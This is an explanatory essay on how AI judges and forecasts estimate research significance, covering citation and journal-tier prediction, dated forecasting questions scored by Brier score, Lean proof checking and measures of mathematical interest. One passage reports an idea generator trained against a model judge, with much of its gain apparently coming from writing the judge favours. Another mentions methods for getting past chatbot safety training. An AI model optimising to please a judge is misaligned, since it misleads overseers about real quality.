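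Without such selection, prediction is harder. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) trained a model to predict how many citations an arXiv paper would collect in five years, also from its title, abstract and date. For papers from early 2021, the rank correlation between predicted and actual citations was 0.62. If the logarithms of both follow a bell curve, the model would pick the more cited of two random papers about 72% of the time. That figure includes pairs from different fields, where the field alone helps predict which paper is cited more. Li and Jacobson also tried to predict PageRank, a measure that gives more weight to citations from highly cited papers. The correlation was 0.47, equivalent to picking the paper with the higher PageRank about 66% of the time.

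Another limitation of the test on 2025 papers is that it measures how well the judge predicts early attention, while Tong and colleagues define impact without a time limit. They used citation counts from 22 July 2026, when the oldest of these papers had been out for less than 19 months and the newest for about seven.

### Ideas written to please the judge

Tong and colleagues also used the smaller of their two main judges, with 4 billion parameters, to train an idea generator. Given a highly cited paper, the generator produced several ideas for follow-up work. The judge compared each idea with all the others, and an idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The team evaluated the ideas without carrying them out. They asked three other language models which of two ideas would get more citations and took the majority vote. The vote favored the trained generator's idea over the untrained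 one's 81.5% of the time.

In the same paper, the team also trained the generator with the small judge as it was before any training on citation data. The generator still won 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. So 23 of the 31.5 points of gain, or almost three quarters, came without citation data. The share was about 60% for more recent starting papers. Much of the gain may therefore reflect the kind of writing that language models tend to rate highly.

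The three voting models predict citations well for real papers, with 84.4% accuracy on Tong and colleagues' pairs. But an idea's abstract, unlike a real paper's, can claim any result because nobody has done the work yet, and the models may accept those claims. Si and colleagues' human reviewers made a similar mistake when they assumed that untried methods would work. Li and Jacobson tested their own idea generator in the same way as Tong and colleagues, with a model as the judge, and it won by a smaller margin, four to three.

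### Learning from journals' decisions

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations accumulate for years after anyone has to make a decision, and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' contacts. They trained models on editors' decisions instead. Experts sorted the journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers. A model then read a short pitch giving only a paper's research question and theoretical framing, and predicted which tier of journal had published the paper, a task where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

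| Who judged 120 pitches in management research | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Eleven leading models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors and board members, average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of doctoral and postdoctoral researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members | 41.6% |
| Best model trained on journals' decisions | 59.2% |

The majority votes exclude pitches with tied votes. In the other seven fields, which had no human comparison, the best trained model scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

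The experts and the leading models did badly in these results partly because of the labels. Naming a tier requires knowing where the journals' boundaries lie as well as which ideas are better. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest one. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches side by side, three leading models picked the one from the higher tier 74% to 79% of the time. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on journals' decisions reached 84.3%, compared with 76.0% before training. Training therefore improved ranking by about 8 points, compared with 28 for naming the tier. The editors also had trouble with the boundaries. Their agreement on the exact tier was barely above chance, but they agreed moderately about the order.

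The trained models' confidence may be more useful to an overseer than their average accuracy. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, the models predicted the right tier 94.6% of the time, averaged over all fields. The editors' confidence did not predict whether they were right. Gong and colleagues suggest using the models to sort the clear cases and sending the rest to human reviewers.

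A model trained directly on pitches and their tiers did much better than one that Gong and colleagues rewarded for reasoning its way to the answer, which scored 40.3%. This fits Polanyi's view that people learn standards of merit from examples and can't state them. But Tong and colleagues' judge writes out its reasons and still predicts citations well, so the result may depend on how the reasoning is trained.

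A journal's tier is still a proxy, and the same one that PLOS ONE and eLife tried to persuade researchers to give up. It also isn't independent of citations, since in seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues checked the experts' tiers against citation figures and lists of leading journals. The pitches come from finished articles, which referees and editors had already helped to shape. Standards also change. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 classified 46.7% of recent pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for one trained on newer decisions. The older model also rated about 50% too many pitches as exceptional.

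### Scoring ideas by the papers that follow

Citations and journal tiers exist only for papers that somebody wrote. Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, extends the approach to ideas that nobody has carried out. A language model generates ideas from the literature up to June 2023, and a computer compares each idea with 27,589 papers from the next 30 months, using a numerical measure of how similar two texts are. Each similar paper gets a score

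*h* = 0.6*c* + 0.4*v*,

where *c* is its citation count, rescaled so that the most cited paper in the collection gets 1, and *v* is 1 if a leading conference accepted it and 0 otherwise. The idea receives the highest *h* among the papers it matches, or 0 if it matches none.

Jiang compared 100 ideas from a system that could look up earlier papers with 100 from the same model without that help. A second model rated the two sets almost identically, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of ten, but their average HindSight scores were 0.297 with lookup and 0.119 without. Among the ideas produced with lookup, those that the second model rated as more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new.

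That may be true, but the score would produce the same pattern even if the judge were right about novelty. An idea that nobody else has had matches nothing and gets 0, whether it is bad or ten years early. Jiang acknowledges this and calls it conformity bias. The score also favors ideas in crowded areas, because they have more papers to match and only the best match counts. The ideas built on earlier papers had nine matches on average, and the others had about three.

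Citations also seem to hardly affect the score, which mostly reflects whether something similar appeared at a leading conference. The median for the better set was 0.403. Acceptance at a leading conference contributes 0.4 by itself, so citations added about 0.003 to the typical idea's score.

Another problem is that the model's training data ran until December 2023, so it could have included some of the papers that Jiang counts as later work. For example, one of the successes in the paper is an idea that matched IP-Adapter, a method for guiding image generators. IP-Adapter came out in August 2023 and had 1,397 citations. Such overlap makes both sets of ideas look more predictive than they were, but it doesn't explain the difference between them, because both came from the same model.

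### When recognition comes late

All these methods assume that the research community recognises important work within a few years, but some famous papers took much longer to be recognised. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for such cases among 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from the number of citations a paper received in its first year to the number in its best year, then added up how far the paper fell below that line each year, relative to its citations that year. Suppose nobody cites a paper in the year it appears or in the next nine, and ten papers cite it in the year after that. It scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45, which is enough for the top 1%. These are some of the highest scorers.

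| Paper | Published | Citations took off |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson on what became principal component analysis, a way to summarise data with many variables | 1901 | 2002 |
| Wilson on estimating a proportion from a sample | 1927 | 1999 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 |

The scores show no clear boundary between these papers and ordinary ones, so Ke and colleagues regard late recognition as a matter of degree. For about 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Even a forecaster who knew everything about statistics in 1901 would have had little chance of predicting who would need Pearson's method a century later.

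Yet extreme cases are rare. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about one in a thousand papers with few or no citations in their first five years will later awaken. Citations can also miss recognition that a paper has received. Niels Bohr replied to Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen in the same year, and physicists argued about their paper for decades before its citations took off. For the great majority of papers, early citations are a fair guide to later ones. An overseer who relies on them will make few mistakes, but some will be about very important papers.

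The mistakes also tend to fall on novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, measured how far 1,056,936 papers from 2001 combined earlier knowledge in new ways, and tracked their citations. According to VoxEU, the novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in counts covering less than five years, and clearly more likely only in counts covering at least nine. *Bias against novelty in science* reports that the novel papers' citations also varied more, and that other fields cited them unusually often while their own field did not. A judge that learns from 19 months of citations could therefore learn to mark down papers that would be among the most cited after ten years.

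Journal tiers don't avoid this bias, because Wang and colleagues also found that novel papers tend to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected. Economics has many similar cases. Gans and Shepherd (1994), in *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, asked more than 140 leading economists, including every living Nobel winner in the subject, about their rejected papers. More than 60% replied. Most of them had been rejected, often repeatedly, and many of the rejected papers later became classics. One was George Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons", about markets in which sellers know more than buyers. Three journals rejected it before a fourth published it in 1970, according to Klein (2010), in *Before They Were Famous*.

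These stories show that journals make serious mistakes, but not how often. Gans and Shepherd asked only people who had become famous, and nobody wrote to them about papers that deserved rejection. The stories are also weaker evidence against Gong and colleagues than they seem. A leading journal finally took Akerlof's paper, so a model trained on where papers end up would have learned to rate it highly. The model would learn to underrate good papers that ended up in an obscure journal or that their authors abandoned.

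### Crowded fields, fashion and feedback

Citation counts also depend on the size of the field. Suppose 40 papers a year deal with testing rural wells and a quarter of them cite *Pooled Testing for Private Wells*, giving it ten citations a year. If 4,000 papers a year deal with language models and one in a hundred cites a trick for writing prompts, the trick gets 40, though it matters far less to its own field. Comparing papers within a field reduces this problem, but the categories are often too broad to remove it. Li and Jacobson decided against adjusting for field partly because the available labels were too coarse.

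Fashion has a similar effect over time. A routine paper on a topic that is about to become popular will collect more citations than an excellent one on a topic that people are leaving. Predicting which topics will become popular takes skill, and it helps researchers who want to be cited. But a foundation that funds rural health isn't looking for the topics that will be crowded in three years. It might even prefer less crowded ones, since a crowded topic can probably do without its money.

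The problem gets worse when people act on the forecasts. Ke and colleagues describe a standard model of citation called *cumulative advantage*, in which papers with more citations attract new ones faster. In one version, the chance that the next citation goes to a paper is proportional to one plus the number it already has. If two equally good papers start with no citations, each can expect half of the citations they later receive between them. But suppose a search engine ranks papers by predicted impact and happens to put the first one on top, which brings it two early citations. The odds for the next citation are then 3 to 1, and the first paper can expect three quarters of all later ones. After 40 more citations, the expected totals are 32 and 10.

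A gap that large would easily qualify the pair for Tong and colleagues' training set. The next version of the judge would then be trained to rate the first paper higher, and its accuracy would look excellent. Funders can create the same loop by supporting work on topics with high predicted impact, because those projects will produce papers that cite each other. One safeguard would be to hide the forecasts for a random sample of papers and measure accuracy only on those.

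Authors can also raise a paper's forecast score without changing the research. Tong and colleagues' judge reads only the title and abstract, so rewriting those is the easiest way to do it.

### Splitting significance into dated questions

A citation count combines many reasons for citing a paper into one number. An overseer could instead ask about several specific consequences, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer. Forecasters would give a probability for each, and the overseer would later check who was right. This breaks significance into parts, most of which anyone can eventually check.

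Suppose the programme officer asks a water engineer and a chemist for forecasts about the wells paper at the end of 2026. The forecasts and outcomes below are invented.

| Question | Deadline | Engineer | Chemist | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a group with no shared authors repeated the trial and found at least 90% of the contaminated wells? | End of 2028 | 70% | 50% | Yes |
| Have three other groups used the method on real wells? | End of 2029 | 40% | 20% | No |
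| Has anyone published an extension to soil or air? | End of 2029 | 20% | 30% | Yes |
| Do most members of a panel of five specialists say that the paper changed work outside pooled testing? | End of 2031 | 30% | 10% | No |

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. The engineer's average is

(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.8² + 0.3²) / 4 = (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.64 + 0.09) / 4 = 0.245,

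which is barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. The chemist's average is (0.25 + 0.04 + 0.49 + 0.01) / 4, or about 0.198.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes that the chance of a yes is *p* but reports *q*, the score they can expect is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²,

and this is lowest when *q* = *p*. Exaggerating one's enthusiasm for a friend's paper therefore costs something, whereas a referee who does so usually pays nothing.

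But four questions are too few to show that the chemist is the better forecaster. If nobody had extended the method to soil or air, the engineer would have won by 0.095 to 0.098. Suppose the better of two forecasters has a true advantage of 0.02 per question, and the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. The overseer would need about 400 questions, or a hundred papers with four questions each, before the advantage reached twice its standard error. Answers about the same paper tend to be correlated, so the real number would be higher. A large funder could collect that many in a year or two, but the rural health foundation couldn't and would have to share forecasters with others.

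The first question is mainly about validity, but it belongs on the list because a result has to be right before it can matter. The last question relies again on experts to judge the work as a whole, but with the advantage of knowing what happened in the meantime. The panel's members may still disagree, as grant reviewers do, so the officer should fix the size of the panel and the wording of the question in advance. Given Wang and colleagues' findings, five years is also too soon to judge very novel work, and a second panel after ten years would be fairer.

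### Can anyone forecast the answers?

Dated questions help an overseer now only if somebody can forecast the answers better than chance. Grant panels' scores explain only about 1% of the variation in later citations, which isn't encouraging. Narrower questions may be easier to forecast, especially those about the result of an experiment.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested this with pairs of methods from AI papers, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training. The correct answer was the method that had won on more of the benchmarks used to compare them. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and let it search earlier papers. On 1,585 new pairs, it was right 77% of the time, again counting an answer only if it was correct in both orders. Without the training, it was right about half the time, and other leading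 models of early 2025 did hardly better.

Human experts found the task hard. On 45 pairs about language models, the majority vote of five researchers who knew the topic was right on 22 (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The gap could be due to chance, though the system had to answer each pair twice and the people only once. The experts were more easily misled by mathematical complexity than the system was, and often chose the more mathematical method when it was the one that failed.

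Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on shortcuts. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing method hardly affected the system's accuracy, and it did about equally well whether the newer method won or lost. It was slightly biased toward longer and more specialised descriptions. Like Gong and colleagues, they found that training directly on outcomes worked best. When they trained the model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%.

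The most realistic test used ideas from Si and colleagues' project that researchers had carried out but not published. The system predicted whether each idea would beat the standard method it aimed to improve, and it was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). This result is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

Later work suggests such forecasts can improve as records accumulate. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running AI models. Giving a model lessons from past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the results by 0.27. When the model helped choose which experiments to run, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with these lessons and 11.6% larger with lessons from other settings. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast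 Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained small models on results from public leaderboards and found that they matched or beat leading models. It did not test whether they help researchers choose ideas.

All of these forecasts are about whether a method will work, but a method can win on every benchmark without anyone needing it. They would help most with the first question in the officer's table. The second and third require predicting what other people will choose to do, and the fourth requires predicting what specialists will think of the work. Nobody has yet measured how well people or models answer such questions about individual papers over five years.

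### Who writes the questions, and what can't wait

A specialist is the best person to suggest questions, because the officer might not know that counties need a certificate for each well, and so might never ask whether any regulator has accepted a pooled result. But whoever is answerable for the money should choose among them, since that decides which consequences count. If the authors write the questions, they will pick ones that they expect to do well on. Even a good list will miss uses that nobody has imagined, and most of the late successes that Ke and colleagues identified became famous through such uses. The officer could add a general question, such as whether any field that the paper doesn't mention has used the method, but forecasters would have little evidence for answering it.

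As in earlier cases, the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose the officer awards 50 points for use by other groups, 10 for an extension and 40 for the panel's approval. With the engineer's forecasts, the wells paper has an expected score of 20 + 2 + 12 = 34 points. A paper on the statistics of pooling, with chances of 10%, 70% and 40%, has an expected score of 5 + 7 + 16 = 28. If the officer instead awards 20 points for use and 40 for an extension, the statistics paper scores higher, by 46 to 28. A health foundation has good reason to prefer the first set of weights, and a mathematics institute the second. Being good at forecasting doesn't give someone special authority to choose between them.

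The research community's weights also can't simply be substituted for an individual researcher's. Fan and colleagues predicted the choices of individual quantum researchers. When they started from Tong and colleagues' citation judge and adjusted it to each person, they scored 0.644, compared with 0.693 when they started from their own model of general preferences. The difference is small given only 70 test choices, but it fits the other evidence that what gets cited differs from what a particular researcher values.

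Some people have to make decisions before any of the questions resolve. The foundation must say this year whether it will pay for the next stage, and a doctoral student can't wait until 2031 to choose a topic. They can use the forecasts, but at first they won't know how far to trust them, because no forecaster starts with a five-year record. Questions that resolve within a year would give an early indication of a forecaster's accuracy, though someone who is good at predicting replications may not be as good at predicting influence. Testing forecasters on old papers is faster, but the specialists remember what happened, and a language model may have read about it, as in Jiang's experiment.

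The decision also affects which questions can be answered. If the foundation funds only papers with high forecasts, it will never learn whether the others would have succeeded, and a low forecast may come true because it discouraged everyone from trying. Funding a few proposals at random would provide a comparison. The counties, by contrast, need to know at once whether the test misses contaminated wells, because their residents are drinking the water now. They can leave it to others to find out whether the paper was important.

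## Mathematics: checked proofs and measures of interest

Anyone forecasting whether a paper will matter usually has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. In mathematics, a computer can remove that doubt by checking the proof, sometimes within a day. AI systems now produce hundreds of proofs, so mathematicians increasingly have to decide which correct results deserve their attention.

### What a proof checker certifies

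A *proof checker* is a program that reads a theorem and its proof in a formal language and confirms that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. Most AI systems for mathematics use Lean, in which a small piece of code, the *kernel*, does the checking. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Lean can check proofs far longer than anyone could read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day.

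The checker shows that the formal statement is true, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches what its author meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. One can write this as "for every number *n*, there is a prime *p* greater than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime". If someone leaves out "greater than *n*", the pair 3 and 5 proves the statement for every *n*, and Lean will accept the proof.

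A short theorem statement is easy to inspect. According to Anthropic, when Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the only Lean written by people was the one-line statement of the theorem. Other theorems rest on many specialised definitions, and an error in any of them can change what the theorem means. The blog dlscience describes how non-experts tried to have a model translate six proofs into Lean. Four versions compiled, but the team hesitated to say how well they matched the original arguments.

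Lean could also confirm the formula in *Pooled Testing for Private Wells*. But the formal statement would assume that a mixture tests positive whenever it contains a contaminated sample, and only a chemist can say whether that is true.

### Sorting 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial solutions to 372 problems. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that 127 of the solved problems initially had Lean proofs. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)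 reported that about 42% of the main results had them. The Xena Project, which promotes formal proof, put the figure at about 45% of the papers.

A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch.

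Mathematicians picked out the most famous results within about a day. The OpenAI model had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, and Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that a human who proved it would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", the highest honour in mathematics. In the early reactions collected in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), Steven Strogatz singled out a faster way to multiply matrices (square tables of numbers), and the physicist Isaac Kim chose five results in quantum physics and computing.

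These judgements were quick because the experts already knew which problems mattered. The number of steps to multiply two matrices with *n* rows grows roughly as *n* to some power, and the new method lowered the best known power from about 2.37 to 2.25. If nothing else changed, this would cut the work for a million rows by a factor of 1,000,000^0.12, or about five. Other things do change, though, and nobody has yet found a case where the method is faster in practice. A programmer looking for a quicker method might therefore ignore the paper, but a mathematician who knows how long researchers have tried to lower that power would see at once why it matters.

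The less famous results took longer to sort. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Lean had checked only one of the thirty. Buzzard reached this view within four days of the release, but another number theorist might have chosen a different seven. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, also a number theorist, found even reading the 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Mathematicians will probably need years to work out exactly what the breakthroughs are, according to Hindustan Times.

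Some of the delay comes from the writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but couldn't understand the paper. Lee writes that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. He already knew the problem was interesting, but that didn't help him find out what the solution added.

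One commentator had GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 rank mathematical discoveries from the past three years, and 59 of Fable's top 100 came from OpenAI's release. Nobody seems to have compared such a ranking with the judgement of specialists who had read the papers. Some of the questions in the release are so specific that mathematicians suspect the model generated them, in which case nobody had decided beforehand that they were worth answering.

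### Making authors explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faces a similar surge in submissions. Its two previous meetings drew about 800 each, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee blames AI for making it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it.

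The committee therefore introduced experimental rules. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and the conference makes every submission public under its authors' names. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

Under these rules, reviewers still judge importance, but authors must do some of the sorting. Someone with twelve new theorems has to choose which to include in at most five papers, which takes some research taste, and colleagues can see the choice. The video shows whether at least one person understands the result, which a proof checker can't show, but a good speaker can explain an unimportant theorem clearly. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching all 1,665 would take about 278 hours.

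### Grading problems before anyone solves them

Experts could save much of this effort by grading a list of open problems for importance once, in advance. Any solution that passed a computer check would receive its problem's grade, so an overseer could value the solution without finding a specialist to read it.

In *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, describes its pilot set of 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The mathematicians who contributed the problems rated how notable a solution to each would be on a four-tier scale.

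| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Build networks that improve a bound in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that large structures can't avoid |
| Solid result | Construct a family of surfaces with any number of singular points, where the surface isn't smooth |
| Major advance | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form a particular group, M23 |
| Breakthrough | Give a method for deciding whether a knot needs exactly one crossing change to untie it |

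Epoch AI calls the list "a preregistration of the interestingness" of its problems. This makes it harder to exaggerate a result afterwards, or to dismiss a problem as trivial because an AI has solved it. The list includes only problems whose solutions a fairly simple program can check. For example, nobody knew how to find a polynomial with the required symmetries, but a computer can quickly test whether a given polynomial has them.

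Contributors may overrate problems from their own research, so an editorial board of three mathematicians reviews the problems. A trained outsider could check some of what the board considers. For example, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* begins its description of the lowest tier with a problem that is at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have tried to solve. These facts are more direct evidence that a problem is old and hard than that it is important.

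The first problem on the list that an AI solved came from the mathematician Will Brian, who had rated it moderately interesting. Brian had predicted that a solution would be publishable in a specialist journal and fairly likely to raise new questions. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that after seeing the solution, Brian planned to publish it, possibly with follow-up work based on the AI's ideas. This matches the prediction, but it is only one case, and Brian both made the prediction and judged the result.

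One expert can also grade a much larger collection. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed thousands of problems of very uneven importance, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that collects them. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom selected 68 of the 652 problems that were still open, based on their interest and difficulty. AI systems had to prove or disprove each one in Lean. The best of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. Anyone who trusts Bloom's selection can interpret that score without knowing the mathematics.

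Bloom, who is also on Epoch AI's board, warns that mathematicians' tastes differ widely, even within the board. Bloom thinks the best possible list is one on which every problem interests at least some mathematicians. Experts therefore still disagree when they grade problems in advance, but they can have the argument once instead of for every new proof.

This approach nearly passes all three tests for a decomposition. A computer checks correctness, a panel judges importance, and a clerk can look up the grade. The method could spread to other sciences. MICDE's *A public registry of machine-reachable scientific problems* lists open questions in several fields, each with its significance and a way to verify an answer.

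### What a grade given in advance can't cover

A grade for a full solution doesn't measure the value of a partial one. Under the Riemann hypothesis, a certain function has no zeros with real part greater than ½. OpenAI's weaker result ruled out zeros with real part greater than ⅞. Experts can grade such milestones separately, but only if they foresee them. A milestone's value can also change quickly. About six weeks later, Alpöge's proof of the full hypothesis made OpenAI's result redundant, although OpenAI's method may still be useful.

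The tiers also only put problems in order, so they don't show how to compare one breakthrough with twenty moderately interesting results.

A problem may be important partly because of the methods that mathematicians expect to need to solve it. In an open letter in September 2026, 28 Fields Medal winners warned that AI companies could close off lines of inquiry by solving open problems without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Epoch AI warns that its checking programs might accept an answer that lacks the new idea the problem's contributor hoped for. Such an answer would receive the problem's grade but only partly deserve it.

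Most importantly, nobody can grade a question before someone has asked it. The same is true of new definitions and theories, which often matter more than the theorems that first used them. Epoch AI acknowledges that its problems tend to be concrete and may not require theory building. An overseer who rewards only solutions to listed problems would not reward someone for inventing a better problem.

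### Programs that look for interesting mathematics

Researchers have tried to fill this gap by writing programs that measure interest directly. The best-known early example is AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the 1970s. It began with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly about sets, and used 243 rules of thumb to define new concepts, look for examples and guess at patterns. One rule was to examine the extreme cases of an interesting function. AM applied this rule to the function that lists a number's divisors and arrived at the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes.

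AM scored each possible task to choose its next one. Each reason for doing a task had a rating, and AM combined the ratings by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, so two reasons rated 300 and 400 counted as 500. AM then multiplied the combined rating by a weighted average of the worth of the action (0.2), the aspect of the concept that the action would fill in (0.3), and the concept itself (0.5). Lenat chose these weights.

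AM arrived at counting numbers, addition, multiplication and primes. It conjectured that every number has a unique factorisation into primes, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742). It also found numbers with more divisors than any smaller number. These were new to Lenat, but Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915.

The measures of interest deserve only part of the credit for this success. Lenat's own judgement also contributed a lot. He wrote the rules, could interrupt the program to name a concept he liked, and decided which of its many concepts counted as discoveries. AM also stopped producing good ideas once it moved beyond basic arithmetic. In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that AM had done well partly because it was written in Lisp. Mathematical concepts have short definitions in Lisp, so small changes to a definition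 often produced another meaningful concept.

Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh compared five such programs, including AM and their own HR, in *On the notion of interestingness in automated mathematical discovery* (2000). Common themes in the programs' measures were whether examples supported a conjecture, how novel or surprising it was, how widely a concept applied, how simple it was, and whether it helped with a task the user had set. HR scored each concept on several measures and added the scores, using weights that the user could change.

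One of HR's best finds was a class of numbers whose number of divisors is itself one of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors, and six divides 12. One of their pleasing properties is that every odd one is a perfect square. An odd number has only odd divisors, so its number of divisors must be odd, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. Colton at first thought the idea was new, but two mathematicians had already published it in 1990. HR could only check whether a concept was new to its own database.

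Another program in the survey, Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, had more influence on working mathematicians. It proposed inequalities between properties of networks and kept those that held for all its stored examples and added information its other conjectures did not. In 1988, Fan Chung proved one about the average distance between points. Mathematicians still had to decide which of Graffiti's many conjectures were worth their time.

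### Learning the formula instead of writing it

Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, tested five of HR's measures and then had a language model write better ones. Their program builds new concepts and conjectures from a few starting ones, and a score for interest guides what it builds on next. The HR measures are simple fractions:

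- *Applicability* is the share of a concept's known cases that are positive examples. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, eight are prime, so "prime" would score 8/20 = 0.4.
- *Comprehensibility* is one divided by the number of steps taken to build the concept, so a concept built in four steps scores 0.25.
- *Parsimony* is one divided by the number of inputs and outputs.
- *Productivity* is the share of the theory's concepts that the program built using this one.
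- *Novelty* compares a concept with others that have the same examples. The formula in the paper gives a higher score to a concept with more duplicates, which is the reverse of what the name suggests.

To test a measure, the researchers counted how many items from a fixed list the program found in 60 seconds. The list for number theory had 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a textbook. The list for a finite field, here a number system with 27 elements, had 67 items that the researchers chose themselves. The table shows the average number of items found.

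| How the program chose what to explore | Starting from zero and counting | Starting from arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility alone | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Sum of HR measures, equal weights | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Measures GPT-4o wrote in one attempt, average | 5.3 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Best measure from repeated rewriting | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
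| Best measure from rewriting with reusable parts | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The equally weighted sum did worse than comprehensibility alone. Novelty and parsimony were hardly better than random choice, so adding them diluted the good measure. This is consistent with Dawes's finding that equal weights usually work well, because equal weights only help when most of the measures carry useful information.

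Repeated rewriting worked much better. A language model wrote several measures, the researchers tested them, and the model combined and altered the best ones over 64 rounds. Starting from arithmetic, the program then found powers and primes. But the best average was only 24 of the 180 items, and results varied widely between runs. One of the best measures scored equality too highly, which led the program to produce many redundant or empty statements.

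Human selection also decided what counted as success, because a measure was kept only if it led to items on the researchers' list. The experiment shows that a program can learn to rediscover textbook mathematics, but not whether the same measure would give a high score to a good concept that no textbook contains. Nothing in the training rewards a measure for doing so.

### Comparing the measures with mathematicians' choices

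In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested measures of interest against choices mathematicians had already made. Most of the data came from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics in Lean. Its contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file. Others appear on curated lists or have a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff compared theorems from the same field and checked how often a measure ranked one that mathematicians had singled out above one they hadn't.

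| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the proof relative to the statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Length of the chain of earlier results behind it | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| How much later theorems use it | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| All features known once someone has proved it | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| A language model that reads only the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
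| Those features and the language model together | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

A weighted combination of measures did better than any single measure. It favours theorems with a short statement and a long proof that draws on several fields. Adding information about a theorem's later use didn't improve the predictions. This isn't very surprising, since thousands of proofs may use a trivial fact about adding zero, while few use Fermat's Last Theorem.

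The results also make Kuhn's weighting problem look smaller, at least for theorems. A single set of weights kept between 91% and 99% of the predictive power of weights fitted separately to each kind of choice. Giving algebra, probability and other fields their own weights did not improve predictions. In Metamath, a separate library, the weights predicted which theorems were on a list of 100 famous ones almost as well as weights fitted to that library (76.9% compared with 77.8%). Individual authors had stable tastes, but these made little difference.

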